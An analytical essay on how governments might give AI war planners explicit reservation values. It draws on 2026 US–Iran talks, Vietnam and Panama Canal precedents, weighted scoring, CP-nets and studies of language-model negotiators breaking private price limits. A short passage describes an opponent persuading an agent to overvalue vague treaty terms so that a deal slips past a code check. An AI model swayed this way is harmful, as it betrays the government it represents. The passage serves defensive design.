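- open the strait fully, without tolls.

A planner given this list would set six floors, one for each issue. The same day, Trump wrote that the points already agreed were "in many ways" better than carrying the military operations to their conclusion. But he added that those points did not matter compared with the danger of Iran getting nuclear power, which he called the only thing that mattered.

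Leaders rarely make public comparisons between a partial settlement and continued fighting, and this one still leaves the bottom line open. Trump may have meant that no gain elsewhere could make up for conceding on the nuclear issue, which would make his nuclear demand an issue floor. Or he may have given the nuclear issue so much weight that a partial Iranian concession on it, added to the rest, would have been enough. If only the nuclear issue mattered, the other five items were not floors, yet American officials told Liptak that Iran's refusal to reopen the strait was also a nonstarter.

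The American offer at the talks may have been softer than the list. Radio Svoboda's *Трамп заявив, що погодився б на призупинення Іраном збагачення урану*, a report in Ukrainian, says the administration had demanded a permanent end to enrichment in Iran for most of the previous year. At Islamabad, it adds, the Americans appeared to propose a 20-year halt. Iran offered five years during the negotiations.

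By 11 May the demand was for a halt over a defined period. Salem wrote in *Clash of perception* that American officials seemed to want at least ten years and the whole stockpile of highly enriched uranium, and that neither side had published its exact terms. Four days later Trump said that 20 years was enough if it was "a real 20 years". In the same exchange with reporters, according to The Free Press Journal's *'20 Years Is Enough'*, he said he stopped reading an Iranian proposal if it contained any form of nuclear activity. In mid-June, according to JNS's *Iran will be able to enrich 'for nonmilitary purposes'* (2026), he said a deal would let Iran enrich uranium at low levels for nonmilitary use.

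On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-point memorandum that declared the war over. It required Iran at minimum to dilute its enriched uranium, and it waived sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The two governments left the future of the nuclear programme to later talks. A planner that had entered the April list as six minimum terms would have rejected the deal Trump signed nine weeks later.

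The signature, though, is not proof of a new minimum. RFE/RL's *Trump Says US Could Start 'Dropping Bombs' If Iran Doesn't 'Behave'* reports that Trump reserved the option of resuming military action if he disliked how Iran carried out the memorandum. He had accepted an interim arrangement that he thought he could leave, and he might have refused the same terms as a permanent peace.

The two governments also understood the text differently. Under Article 5, Iran would use its best efforts to arrange safe passage through the strait, free of charge for only 60 days. Iran took this as American recognition of its right to manage the strait. The United States and the Gulf states thought it only obliged Iran to let ships through. According to Geo News' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026), Iran then fired on ships that it said had used an unapproved route, and the United States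 revoked a licence for Iranian oil sales on 7 July. American strikes began the same day, and each side accused the other of breaking the deal first, as Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026) reported. Each government had accepted the memorandum on its own reading, and there may have been no single reading that both preferred to war.

### Four weeks of American positions, and a divided Iran

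Trump's party lost both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Vice President JD Vance blamed the war. Five days later, Trump called renewed attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress towards an agreement (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). On 12 November he wrote that the United States did not need a deal, and he moved Vance to domestic work (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). A week later he wanted a nuclear agreement that would outlast future presidents (Hilotin, *Iran war at crossroads*, 2026).

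On 20 November Trump said that Iran wanted a deal, but not one acceptable to him. On 26 November he told American troops that he was giving Iran "every chance to make a deal" (Israel National News, *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*). On 1 December he ruled out an agreement "in any way, shape, or form" (The Korea Times, *Trump says US is not looking for an agreement with Iran*, 2026). The same day Qatar, which was mediating, said that contacts among all the parties were continuing (IBTimes UK, *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*).

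These statements could reflect real changes of mind or attempts to put pressure on Iran, and an outsider cannot tell which. Some of them fit a coherent strategy. Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Secretary of State Marco Rubio telling allied ministers that sustained economic pressure was a third option besides renewed war and a weak deal. If a naval blockade wears Iran down and does the United States little harm, waiting becomes more attractive, and the least that Washington should accept goes up. "We don't need a deal" could then mean that current offers fall below that level, not that Washington would reject every offer. But Alan Eyre, a former American diplomat, told Reuters that Iran could not last under the blockade and would eventually escalate. If he is right, waiting is worse for Washington than it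 looks.

Iran's position was also hard to read. It set seven preconditions but had not published their details by early November. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called keeping the highly enriched uranium in Iran a red line, but said in the same interview that a "fair solution" was possible. Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026) reports that Iranian authorities had earlier mentioned diluting the uranium under international supervision. Diluting it inside Iran would respect Araghchi's red line, so his position was less rigid than it sounded.

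Everyone who spoke to Reuters for its November report said the talks were stuck on the order of steps. Iran wanted the blockade lifted, its frozen assets released and its oil sales restored before any substantive talks. The United States wanted simultaneous steps and verifiable nuclear commitments from the start. Who moves first can therefore determine whether a package meets a leader's minimum, even when the final terms are the same.

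Political analysts told Reuters that nobody inside Iran was in a position to agree a deal. Hardliners had seen the parliament speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, suffer politically for his part in the interim agreement, and Eyre said that everyone was "scared of being the softest hardliner". Japan's leaders were also divided in 1945, but the emperor could break the tie.

### McNaughton's percentages

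On 24 March 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara a memo that assigned percentages to American aims in Vietnam. He gave 70 percent to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage the country's reputation as a guarantor, 20 percent to keeping South Vietnam and its neighbours out of Chinese hands, and 10 percent to a better, freer life for the South Vietnamese. The memo later became public with the Pentagon Papers.

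The numbers give the aims' relative weights as well as their order. Reputation outweighs the other two combined, so a plan that protects it should be preferred to one that improves life in South Vietnam but leaves the United States looking beaten. An official who read only the public speeches of the time would probably have guessed otherwise.

To apply the weights, a planner also has to score each outcome on each aim. The scores below are invented, on a scale where 0 is the worst result and 1 the best:

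| Outcome | Reputation (70) | Territory (20) | Life in the South (10) | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition government, Americans leave | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 49 |
| Two more years of war, then withdrawal and a later collapse | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 43 |
| Coalition government, if allies see it as a defeat | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 42 |

The coalition government scores six points higher than two more years of war, but one point lower if its reputation score drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The term with the largest weight, "humiliating defeat", is also the vaguest, because McNaughton did not define it.

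His percentages also lacked a threshold. They rank an outcome scoring 49 above one scoring 43, but because they give no weight to American lives and money, they cannot be used to tell whether either is better than fighting on. McNaughton even saw some value in losses. He wrote that the United States had to come out as a "good doctor" that had kept its promises, taken risks and been bloodied. Casualties lower the value of fighting in the bargaining model, but on McNaughton's view some would raise it, at least for a time, by showing allies that America had tried.

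McNaughton listed two other considerations without giving them weights. The country should emerge without unacceptable taint from the methods it used, which sounds like a minimum requirement, and helping a friend was not an aim. All of this was one official's advice to his superior, and President Johnson had not signed any of it. By January 1966 McNaughton was writing that the present aim was to avoid humiliation and that the original reasons for going in were largely academic. A planner that still used the 1965 weights would have relied on figures McNaughton himself had moved away from.

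### What ambiguity does for a leader

It is tempting to treat vagueness as a defect that better questions would remove. Often, however, a leader has something to gain from it.

Leaving a bottom line unsettled can hold a coalition together. Japan's six council members could go on governing with different minimums until events forced them to choose, and even then the choice nearly broke the government. Vague wording played a similar role between enemies in June 2026. Mohanad Hage Ali of the Carnegie Middle East Center told Reuters that the memorandum's vagueness reflected the difficulty of the issues. A precise article on the strait might have prevented the signing.

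Leaders also speak to audiences that want different things. Salem describes Iranian state media presenting every position as one of strength, consistent with the government's wish to show its public a victory. The European officials in the Reuters report thought a deal likely only if both sides made concessions to third parties, chiefly the Gulf states. Iran could then say it had met regional demands rather than American ones. It might accept a step described as a favour to Oman but reject the same step described as a surrender to Washington.

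A leader who has been vague can also retreat more easily. Iklé and Leites explain that a negotiator can commit his prestige to certain terms to convince the opponent that he will accept nothing less. He can then accept less only by losing face. Trump's terms moved from an end to enrichment to a 20-year halt and then to low-level enrichment in about two months. That was probably easier because his government had never published its exact terms.

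If a planner resolves the ambiguity on its own, these benefits can disappear without anyone deciding to give them up. A planner that treated the April list as binding would have planned for more fighting in June. One that relied on Trump's remark that the agreed points were in many ways better than war might have counted the Islamabad terms as nearly good enough. The 1 December statement, taken literally, leaves no acceptable settlement, so every plan would run until Iran collapses. Each reading leads to different deployments, and once ships and brigades have moved, the leader has fewer options than his words left open. A written minimum can also leak or reach a coalition partner who had been content not to ask.

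Splitting the difference between opening positions is no safer. Suppose Arvia opens by demanding five districts, which is its real minimum without a guarantee, and Beland offers none. A planner that treats the midpoint as fair will recommend two or three districts, but Arvia's leader would fight rather than accept that. Iklé and Leites describe outsiders making this mistake when one side defends the status quo and the other makes a bold demand.

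But vagueness also let Washington and Tehran sign a text that they read in opposite ways, and the fighting resumed in under three weeks. A planner that had flagged, before the signing, the question of whether Iran might charge tolls on the sixty-first day would have helped both governments. Software can point out that two statements conflict and show which plans depend on the conflict, but it has no authority to decide which statement the president meant.

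### What a specification has to be able to record

A single number can't capture most of this material. Arvia's government might fill in its planner's record as shown below. The defence minister leads a party that the leader needs for his majority. The last column is the staff's estimate of a vote.

| Package | Leader | Defence minister | Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five districts, no guarantee | Yes | Yes | Probably yes |
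| Four districts, guarantee in force before Arvia's army pulls back | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| Four districts, guarantee promised for next year | Undecided | No | Probably no |
| Three districts, a guarantee and reparations | Never asked | Never asked | Not estimated |

The planner should distinguish "undecided" from "never asked". A short conversation may fill the blank in the last row, where the leader was never asked. But he has already thought about the promised guarantee and could not decide, so asking him again tomorrow may only produce an answer he will not stand by.

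The second row has to show the disagreement, including who holds each position and what each person expects from more fighting. A bad month at the front may change the minister's answer if he refuses to settle for four districts because he thinks the army can take seven, but it won't if he refuses because his voters live in the fifth district.

Each package needs to include its conditions. The second and third rows, for example, contain the same land and guarantee and differ only in when the guarantee takes effect. Each entry also needs a date and a source, so that a remark to reporters does not overwrite an answer the leader gave in private after a long discussion.

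The planner can use such a record even if it is incomplete. Arvia's short offensive would probably end at four districts, so it is only worth its losses if the leader can persuade his defence minister to accept that or govern without him. The long offensive is riskier and would bring heavier losses, but it might win enough land to satisfy everyone. The planner should ask the leader about the minister before it ranks the two campaigns. It need not ask whether he would accept three districts and reparations, because neither campaign is likely to end there.

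## Giving the planner explicit reservation values

Arvia's record covers four packages. If Beland offers a fifth, such as four districts with a weaker guarantee and some reparations, the planner has no entry for it and someone must ask the leader. A government can avoid this by giving the planner numbers it can use to work out an answer for any package. These can be one overall reservation value, a floor for each issue, or a weighted score with a threshold.

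### What each kind of number can do

An overall reservation value is a single figure, such as the house seller's $400,000 or the 0.45 of the province that A needed. It works when the parties bargain over the amount of one thing. In a war over a province, a port and reparations, "at least 45" has no meaning until someone decides how many points the port is worth.

Floors avoid that question. The leader lists the least he will accept on each issue, for example half the territory and the return of every prisoner. Staff officers can check a draft treaty against the list clause by clause, and a minister can tell whether the list is right without using a formula. But floors leave no room for trades between issues.

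A weighted score does allow trades. For each issue, the staff set a range of possible outcomes and give each outcome a value v, from 0 for the worst in the range to 1 for the best. The leader gives each issue a weight w, and the weights add up to 100. A package is acceptable if:

w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + … + wₙ × vₙ ≥ T

The threshold T is the leader's reservation point expressed as a score. The bargaining model derives it from the odds and costs of continuing the war. McNaughton's percentages for Vietnam were weights of the kind used in such a score.

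Analysts used this method long before language models existed. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, surveyed its use in decisions such as where to build an airport. The method is also standard in research on negotiating software. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, describe an international competition, held every year since 2010, in which each program bargains with a private weighted sum of this kind. They cite a finding that a strategy with no model of its opponent beat the strongest entries from four of those years by exploiting regularities in the weighted sums. Good results in the competition are therefore weak evidence that a program could handle a peace treaty.

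### Packages with the same score

Suppose the leader of a third invented state, Corvia, is fighting to recover a lost territory. He gives the territory a weight of 50, an outside security guarantee 30 and reconstruction money from the enemy 20. His threshold is 45. Three of the packages on offer have the same score:

| Package | Territory | Guarantee | Money | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: 40% of the territory, full guarantee, no money | 20 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
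| Q: 80% of the territory, no guarantee, half the money | 40 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| R: no territory, full guarantee, all the money | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |

If the leader had instead set a territory floor of 50 percent, the planner would reject P, which the leader might welcome because it protects the land he gets, even though he wanted more. With the weighted score, the planner would accept Q, which the leader might never sign because the enemy could come back for the land a year later. It would also accept R, which would end the war without his recovering any of the territory.

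Q passes because the formula values each issue independently of the others. The leader probably doesn't, since land is worth more to him if he can keep it. Suppose he expects that, without a guarantee, he would in effect lose half the value of any land he recovered. The land in Q is then worth 20 points, the package scores 30, and the planner rejects it. But if he gave the guarantee 30 points partly because it protects the land, this change counts that protection twice, and the staff would have to ask him for the weights again.

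A simpler fix is to add floors to the score. If the leader will sign nothing without a guarantee and nothing that returns less than a fifth of the territory, Q and R fail those conditions and P passes. The staff should check that each condition really is a floor, for example by asking whether he would sign a deal with the whole territory, all the money and no guarantee, which scores 70. If he hesitates, he may only have meant that the guarantee matters a great deal, in which case a larger weight would describe his view better.

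A planner that has floors also needs the score. Corvia's weights imply a floor of zero on every issue, because the leader could give up all the territory, the whole guarantee or all the money and still pass the threshold if he got everything else. A planner that had only those three floors would accept a treaty that gave Corvia nothing.

### Weights in the Panama Canal talks

American negotiators have used weighted scores in real diplomacy. In the 1970s the United States and Panama were negotiating a replacement for the 1903 treaty that governed the canal. According to Country Studies, President Gerald Ford sped up the talks in mid-1975, but they became deadlocked over the treaty's duration, Panama's share of the canal's revenue, the amount of land American bases would occupy, and an American demand for a renewable lease of 40 or 50 years on the bases.

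Howard Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) describes how the American negotiators prepared with help from Decisions and Designs, a Washington consulting firm. Together they broke the treaty into ten issues and set a range of possible outcomes for each. The firm's analysts then asked the negotiators how much each issue mattered across its range and derived the weights from their answers.

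The usual way to ask such questions is to have a negotiator imagine the worst treaty, in which all four deadlocked issues have gone as badly as they could, and pick the issue he would most like to move to its best outcome. In an invented example, he picks the lease and gives that move 100 points. He then judges the others against it, giving 80 to the size of the bases, 60 to the treaty's duration and 20 to the revenue. Dividing each figure by the total of 260 gives weights of about 38, 31, 23 and 8 percent. The procedure forces him to compare actual changes in the treaty, which he doesn't have to do if someone asks how important the bases are.

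The American team could use its weights to compare draft packages. It also estimated Panama's weights, to look for concessions that mattered little to the United States and a lot to Panama. The weights did not determine what the United States would accept, and they came from the negotiators rather than from the senators who had to approve the result. In 1978 the Senate approved the two canal treaties by 68 votes to 32, one more than necessary, after adding a condition about the American right to use force to keep the canal open.

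*Negotiation of International Oil Tanker Standards* describes how another American team prepared in a similar way for an international conference on tanker safety and pollution. The analysts built a scoring model that also covered the views of many of the other countries, and refined it with the negotiators as the conference approached. The negotiators found the model useful for evaluating proposals and anticipating other countries' positions, but this is their own assessment, and there was no comparable team without a model to judge it against. Both teams also used the scores to prepare people who then made their own judgements at the table, which is a more modest use than telling a war planner when to stop.

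### Keeping the weights honest

A weight has meaning only for a particular range. Corvia's weight of 50 for territory applies to a range from none of it to all of it. Suppose the staff decide that only results between 30 and 60 percent are realistic, and rescale the values so that 30 percent counts as 0 and 60 percent as 1, but leave the weight at 50. A package with 35 percent of the territory and a full guarantee used to score 47.5 and pass. Now it scores about 38 and fails, although the leader's preferences have not changed. The correct weight for the narrower range is 15, and the threshold has to drop from 45 to 30.

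The staff can check a set of weights against answers the leader has already given about whole packages. Arvia's leader would accept five districts without a guarantee or four with one, but would refuse four without a guarantee or three with one. Corvia's weights would be wrong for him, because they give only 25 points for five of the ten districts. Weights of 80 for territory, 10 for the guarantee and 10 for reparations, with a threshold of 40, reproduce all four answers.

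Weights of 60, 10 and 30 with a threshold of 30 also fit the four answers. A package of three districts with full reparations and no guarantee falls short by six points under one set of weights and passes by 18 under the other. None of the four answers involved reparations, so they put no limit on that weight. The staff should ask about a package that includes reparations before they trust either set.

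Advisers do not always need to agree on the exact figures. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* describes a company board choosing a safer version of a product. The people involved found that they did not need a consensus on every number, because the model gave the same answer across their disagreements. Corvia's staff can run the same check on P. If five points move from the guarantee to the territory, P scores 47 and still passes, but if ten points move, it scores 44 and fails. Two advisers who differ by five points can therefore leave the difference unresolved, but if they differ by ten they need to take it to the leader.

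### Hard limits and penalties

A government can enter a floor as a hard constraint or as a penalty. With a hard constraint, the planner discards every package below the floor, whatever else it contains. With a penalty, the planner keeps those packages but deducts points for the shortfall.

P falls ten percentage points short of a 50 percent territory floor. If the penalty is a quarter of a point for each percentage point, P's score drops from 50 to 47.5 and P remains acceptable. If it is a full point, the score drops to 40 and the planner rejects P. When the penalty is low, the planner may therefore accept some reconstruction money in exchange for breaking a floor that the leader said he would never give up. As the penalty rises, the planner behaves more and more as it would under a hard constraint.

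Hard constraints suit decisions that a side controls. Arvia can refuse to sign a treaty, so a planner can rule out signing one that leaves prisoners in Beland's camps. But because Arvia can't guarantee where its army will stand after a campaign, a planner that had to discard every campaign that might end with fewer than four districts would reject the long offensive and probably everything else, since even staying on the defensive carries some risk of losing ground. For campaigns, the government could cap the probability of ending below the floor, at 10 percent for example, or deduct points in proportion to that probability.

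The two approaches also fail differently when the war is going badly. If no achievable settlement meets a hard constraint, the planner has none to propose, and it should tell the leader so before planning another year of fighting. With a penalty, some package always has the highest score, so the planner may keep recommending settlements without anyone noticing that they all fall below the floor.

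### How a reservation value shapes offers

A negotiator's reservation value should affect its offers from the start. In *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024) worked out the best sequence of offers for an agent that knows its own reservation value and has estimated how likely the other side is to accept each offer. In their example, Bo wants to eat out with Ace and has time to propose only one restaurant. If Ace says no, Bo gets nothing in one version and eats a frozen meal worth 0.2 to him in the other.

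| Proposal | Worth to Bo | Chance that Ace agrees | Expected value, no fallback | Expected value, frozen meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.5 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Sushi | 0.9 | 20% | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 90% | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Without the frozen meal, Bo should propose fast food, which Ace will probably accept. Having the frozen meal to fall back on means he loses less if Ace refuses, so he should propose sushi instead. The best proposal changes once the frozen meal is worth more than about 0.13.

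When there is time for several proposals, the method of Florijn and colleagues builds a list by repeatedly adding the proposal that raises the expected value most, and sorts it from Bo's favourite to his least favourite. With three rounds and the frozen meal as his fallback, Bo should propose sushi, then Italian, then fast food, for an expected value of about 0.48. Bo concedes more with each proposal, and he can leave out any that is worth less to him than the frozen meal.

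Suppose Bo believes that the freezer holds a meal worth 0.2 to him, but it is actually empty. He proposes sushi, which has an expected value of 0.18 to him, when proposing fast food would have had an expected value of 0.27. In a war, the fallback is fighting on, so a planner that overrates its side's chances in the next campaign will make the same mistake and open with terms that the enemy is too likely to refuse.

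The proof assumes that the chances of acceptance stay fixed and that making an offer carries no penalty. At a peace conference, each side learns something about the other from a refusal, and people die between rounds. So the method supports the general point that a better fallback justifies bolder offers, but it can't provide a timetable of concessions for a real negotiation.

### Do language-model agents keep to their own limit?

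A government could give these numbers to a language-model agent and have it screen offers or bargain with the other side. Researchers have tested whether such agents respect a private limit in commercial bargaining.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five models released in 2025 haggle over goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings. The models were DeepSeek-V3-0324, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each played both buyer and seller against all five, including itself, over the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each agent's instructions gave its exact limit, forbade deals beyond it and set out steps for checking a price before accepting. The agents could exchange messages but made binding offers through separate commands, so the researchers could distinguish firm prices from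 talk. On 200 of the items, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the correct result was no deal.

Every model broke its own limit in fewer than 1 percent of negotiations where a deal was possible. Where no deal was possible, buyers broke theirs in at most 0.4 percent of negotiations, while sellers' rates ranged from zero for o3 to 2.3 percent for GPT-4.1.

The averages don't show how much the results depended on the opponent. When o3 was the buyer and no deal was possible, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 23 of 200 negotiations (11.5 percent) and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 19 of 200 (9.5 percent). Neither model did this against the other four buyers. A government that tested GPT-4.1 only against those four would have concluded that it never sells below its limit.

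A model can also keep to its limit and still bargain badly. When a deal was possible, Gemini 2.5 Flash as the buyer almost never paid more than its limit, but it conceded quickly and captured only 24 percent of the available gain in the deals it made, compared with 47 percent for o3.

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller open models to negotiate. In principle, a deal beyond the limit counted as infinitely bad, which made the limit a hard constraint. But in the reinforcement-learning stage, where the models learned by trial and error, the reward did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a losing deal. This training made the models close more deals but lose some of their earlier skill at getting better terms. The researchers propose adding explicit penalties for breaking the limit. Similarly, a constraint that a government writes into the specification can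 be missing from the reward used to train the planner.

In that test, the agents received their limit as a number. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had the agents calculate it. A seller with a known production cost bargained with a buyer over the quantity and total payment in a supply contract. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Both had instructions to refuse any contract on which they expected to lose money. To follow them, the seller had to check that the payment covered its cost, and the buyer had to estimate how many units it would sell when demand was uncertain.

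Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part. In the 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained against itself, the flagship models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, never accepted a loss-making contract. Mid-tier models did so in 0.6 percent of their negotiations, and the oldest and weakest tier in 19.2 percent. GPT-4o-mini, at 36.2 percent, accounted for much of that last figure. In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. The models often sounded confident when they accepted these contracts, so reading an agent's explanation would not have exposed the mistake.

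The comparison between the two tests is rough, since they used different models and tasks. But the errors in the supply contracts were mostly in arithmetic that a short program could have checked. So if a government enters the inputs for a reservation point instead of a finished one, ordinary code should do the calculation, especially when the model is old. The supply contract study did not test whether the agents would walk away when they should, because a profitable contract was always available. Agents reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time, and the flagship models did so every time.

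De Avila-Armenta and colleagues enforced the limit in code. In their simulated freight market, carriers and shippers bargained over transport prices. Each agent had a legal range of offers, and the software treated anything outside it as an illegal move. After an illegal move, the agent had two more tries, and if both failed it lost the negotiation. A carrier could therefore never agree to less than its minimum.

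The nine language models, which ran on a single workstation and had between 1 and 72 billion parameters, still bargained badly. They lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest conventional programs and won none. As carriers, eight of the nine earned less on average than the route's reference price. The code allowed this because it set a carrier's minimum 7.5 percent below the reference price, so an agent could obey its limit in every negotiation and still lose money by settling just above it. The models were small, and the researchers work for a company that develops automated freight negotiation, so the contest is weak evidence of how the best models would do.

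The enforcement also made some agents lose good deals. One model tried three times to accept an offer but filled in a field that the rules required it to leave blank, and the software ended the talks. Another was so slow that it hit the time limit on nearly every call and made a deal only 2.5 percent of the time. It still outscored the weakest conventional program in the carrier role, because a failed negotiation scored zero and that program lost money on average.

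### From haggling over prices to peace terms

In all three tests, an agent that failed to reach a deal got zero, so refusing was safe. In war, a refusal means more fighting, and a planner that rejects an acceptable offer because of a formatting error could cause thousands of deaths. The breach rates measure only the opposite error, accepting too little. A test for peace terms would also have to count wrong refusals and subtract the harm done by the fighting that follows them.

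The effect of a strong opponent probably carries over, because a government's negotiators will try to get the other side to accept less than it should. Anyone testing an agent should therefore set it against the most skilful opponent available and report the worst result alongside the average. The newer models' low failure rates are encouraging, but one failure in 200 is easier to absorb for a shop that makes thousands of sales than for a country that signs one treaty. There is also a risk that an agent that knows its limit will reveal it.

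Comparing a total with a threshold is simple arithmetic, so a government has no reason to leave it to a language model. Peace terms require a harder step first, because someone has to turn the treaty's wording into values for the formula. The price tests didn't need this step because each offer was already a number. Suppose Corvia's enemy offers half the territory, half the money and an allied promise to "consult" if anyone attacks. The land and money earn 35 points. If the planner values the promise at 0.3, the package scores 44 and fails. At 0.4, it scores 47 and passes.

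An opponent can get this package through without changing the agent's limit, by persuading the agent that a promise to consult is worth slightly more than it first thought. The check in code will then approve the deal because the total is above 45. Enforcing the threshold protects the government only if the values come from people it trusts or from a separate model that never reads the opponent's arguments.

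### Using scores to find overlap

If the planner has scores for both sides, it can check whether any given package is acceptable to both. Suppose Corvia's staff estimate that the enemy assigns 60 points to keeping the territory, 30 to avoiding payments and 10 to preventing the guarantee, and that the enemy needs at least 65 points to prefer peace.

| Package | Corvia (needs 45) | Enemy (needs 65) |
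|---|---|---|
| P: 40% of the territory, full guarantee, no money | 50 | 66 |
| Q: 80% of the territory, no guarantee, half the money | 50 | 37 |
| Half the territory, a half-strength guarantee, no money | 40 | 65 |

P is in the zone of agreement and Q is not. If the planner also had a territory floor of 50 percent, it would find no zone of agreement. Of the packages that give Corvia at least half the territory and that the enemy would accept, the best for Corvia is the last one in the table, and it falls five points short of Corvia's reservation value. The planner would then plan more fighting, although P is better than the war by Corvia's own weights.

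The planner gives a clear yes or no for each package, which a ranked list can't always do for a package nobody has ranked. That answer is only as reliable as the weights, which may be out of date, and the enemy's weights are an outsider's estimate. If Corvia's staff moved five points of the enemy's weight from avoiding payments to keeping the territory, P would score 64 for the enemy and drop out of the zone. The planner should therefore report the one-point margin along with the yes, so the leader knows to find out more about what the enemy wants before relying on the answer.

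## Giving the planner a ranked list of outcomes

Corvia's leader had to put a number on a security guarantee before his planner could judge any treaty that included one. A leader can skip that step by ranking the possible endings of the war from best to worst, with "fight on" included as one more entry. Only the endings ranked above "fight on" are acceptable.

Leaders already rank outcomes. In August 1945 Emperor Hirohito had to choose between surrender on one condition and continuing the war, but he did not need to express the value of the imperial house as a percentage. Advisers can also check a ranking by reading it. A minister with no opinion on whether a guarantee deserves 30 points or 35 will notice at once if the list puts a treaty he hates above one he likes. But a ranking is only as firm as the preferences behind it. The negotiator in Iklé and Leites' disarmament example, who had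 not decided whether 12 inspections were better than no treaty, could not have ranked the two.

### What an order leaves out

Suppose a leader ranks four endings: victory, compromise, a frozen line (the shooting stops where the armies stand, without a treaty) and defeat. His staff estimate that fighting on would bring victory with probability 0.6 and defeat otherwise, at a cost of 0.15. If victory is worth 1 and defeat 0, fighting on is worth 0.45. Two leaders could give this same order and still need opposite advice:

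| Ending | Worth to a leader who values compromise highly | Worth to a leader who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Victory | 1 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Frozen line | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Defeat | 0 | 0 |
| Best response if the enemy offers the compromise | Settle | Fight on |

The entry for "fight on" separates the two leaders, because one would rank it below the compromise and the other above. But each ranking holds only for the forecast the leader had in mind. If the chance of victory rises to 0.8, fighting on is worth 0.65. A leader who values the compromise at 0.8 should still take it, while one who values it at 0.5 should have taken it before and should now refuse. A planner with only the old list cannot tell these two apart.

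A planner with a ranked list can still infer that an ending the leader preferred to fighting on remains acceptable when the forecast for the war gets worse, and that one he refused remains unacceptable when the forecast improves. These inferences hold as long as the news that changed the forecast does not also change the value of the ending itself. For example, a weakened army could make a treaty less valuable by making it easier for the enemy to break.

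The staff can learn more about how the leader values the outcomes by asking him where "fight on" falls in his ranking under several forecasts. If he would take the compromise when the chance of victory is 0.6 but not when it is 0.8, and fighting costs 0.15 in both cases, then the compromise is worth between 0.45 and 0.65 to him, on a scale where defeat is 0 and victory is 1. This gives the planner a rough value without the leader having to state a number.

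### Too many packages to put in order

A list of four possible endings to a war is short, but a treaty on five issues with four possible outcomes each can take 4⁵ = 1,024 forms. Ranking them all could take nearly 8,800 pairwise comparisons, even with the most efficient sequence of questions. At one comparison a minute, that is more than 18 eight-hour working days.

The planner mainly needs to know which packages rank above "fight on", and that takes fewer answers from the leader than a full ranking. Suppose the outcomes on each of the five issues are numbered from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If the leader accepts the package with a 3 on every issue, he should also accept the 31 others that are at least as good on every issue. If he refuses it, he should also refuse the 242 others that are no better on any issue. This shortcut assumes that his ranking of the outcomes on each issue doesn't depend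 on the rest of the treaty.

Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, drop that assumption. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) defines them as graphs that record which preferences depend on which others, where each preference holds "all else being equal". *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the usual example of a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish.

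Arvia's leader has a preference of this kind. Beland proposes that an unarmed buffer zone replace Arvian troops on the new border. If an outside power guarantees Arvia's security, he likes the idea because he could send soldiers home. Otherwise he wants the troops to stay. His staff write down four statements, each of which assumes that the rest of the package stays the same:

- He prefers five districts to four.
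- He prefers a guarantee to none.
- With a guarantee, he prefers the buffer zone to troops.
- Without a guarantee, he prefers troops to the buffer zone.

To compare two packages, the planner looks for a series of steps from one to the other, each of which changes a single issue for the better. Starting from four districts, no guarantee and a buffer zone, it can replace the buffer zone with troops, then add a guarantee, then replace the troops with a buffer zone.

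The leader then answers three questions. He would accept four districts with a guarantee and troops, he would accept five without a guarantee if the troops stayed, and he would refuse four without a guarantee even with troops. The planner can fill in most of the rest:

| Package | Acceptable? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Five districts, guarantee, buffer zone | Yes | Better than a package he accepted |
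| Five districts, guarantee, troops | Yes | Better than a package he accepted |
| Four districts, guarantee, buffer zone | Yes | Better than a package he accepted |
| Four districts, guarantee, troops | Yes | His answer |
| Five districts, no guarantee, troops | Yes | His answer |
| Five districts, no guarantee, buffer zone | Unknown | No series of steps settles it |
| Four districts, no guarantee, troops | No | His answer |
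| Four districts, no guarantee, buffer zone | No | Worse than a package he refused |

His statements never compared land with the guarantee. No series of improvements leads from four districts with a guarantee to five without one, or the reverse, so the planner had to ask about both outcomes. A CP-net therefore contains little information about trade-offs between separate issues.

Large treaties also raise a computing problem. According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), a computer can find the best package quickly if the dependencies are not circular, but deciding whether one package beats another is NP-hard. No known method for an NP-hard problem stays fast as the number of issues grows. War planners need this harder calculation because the leader's ideal package is already obvious and the enemy will not sign it, so they have to compare the others.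 A computer can check every route among 1,024 packages, but it may not be able to do so for a treaty of 40 clauses.

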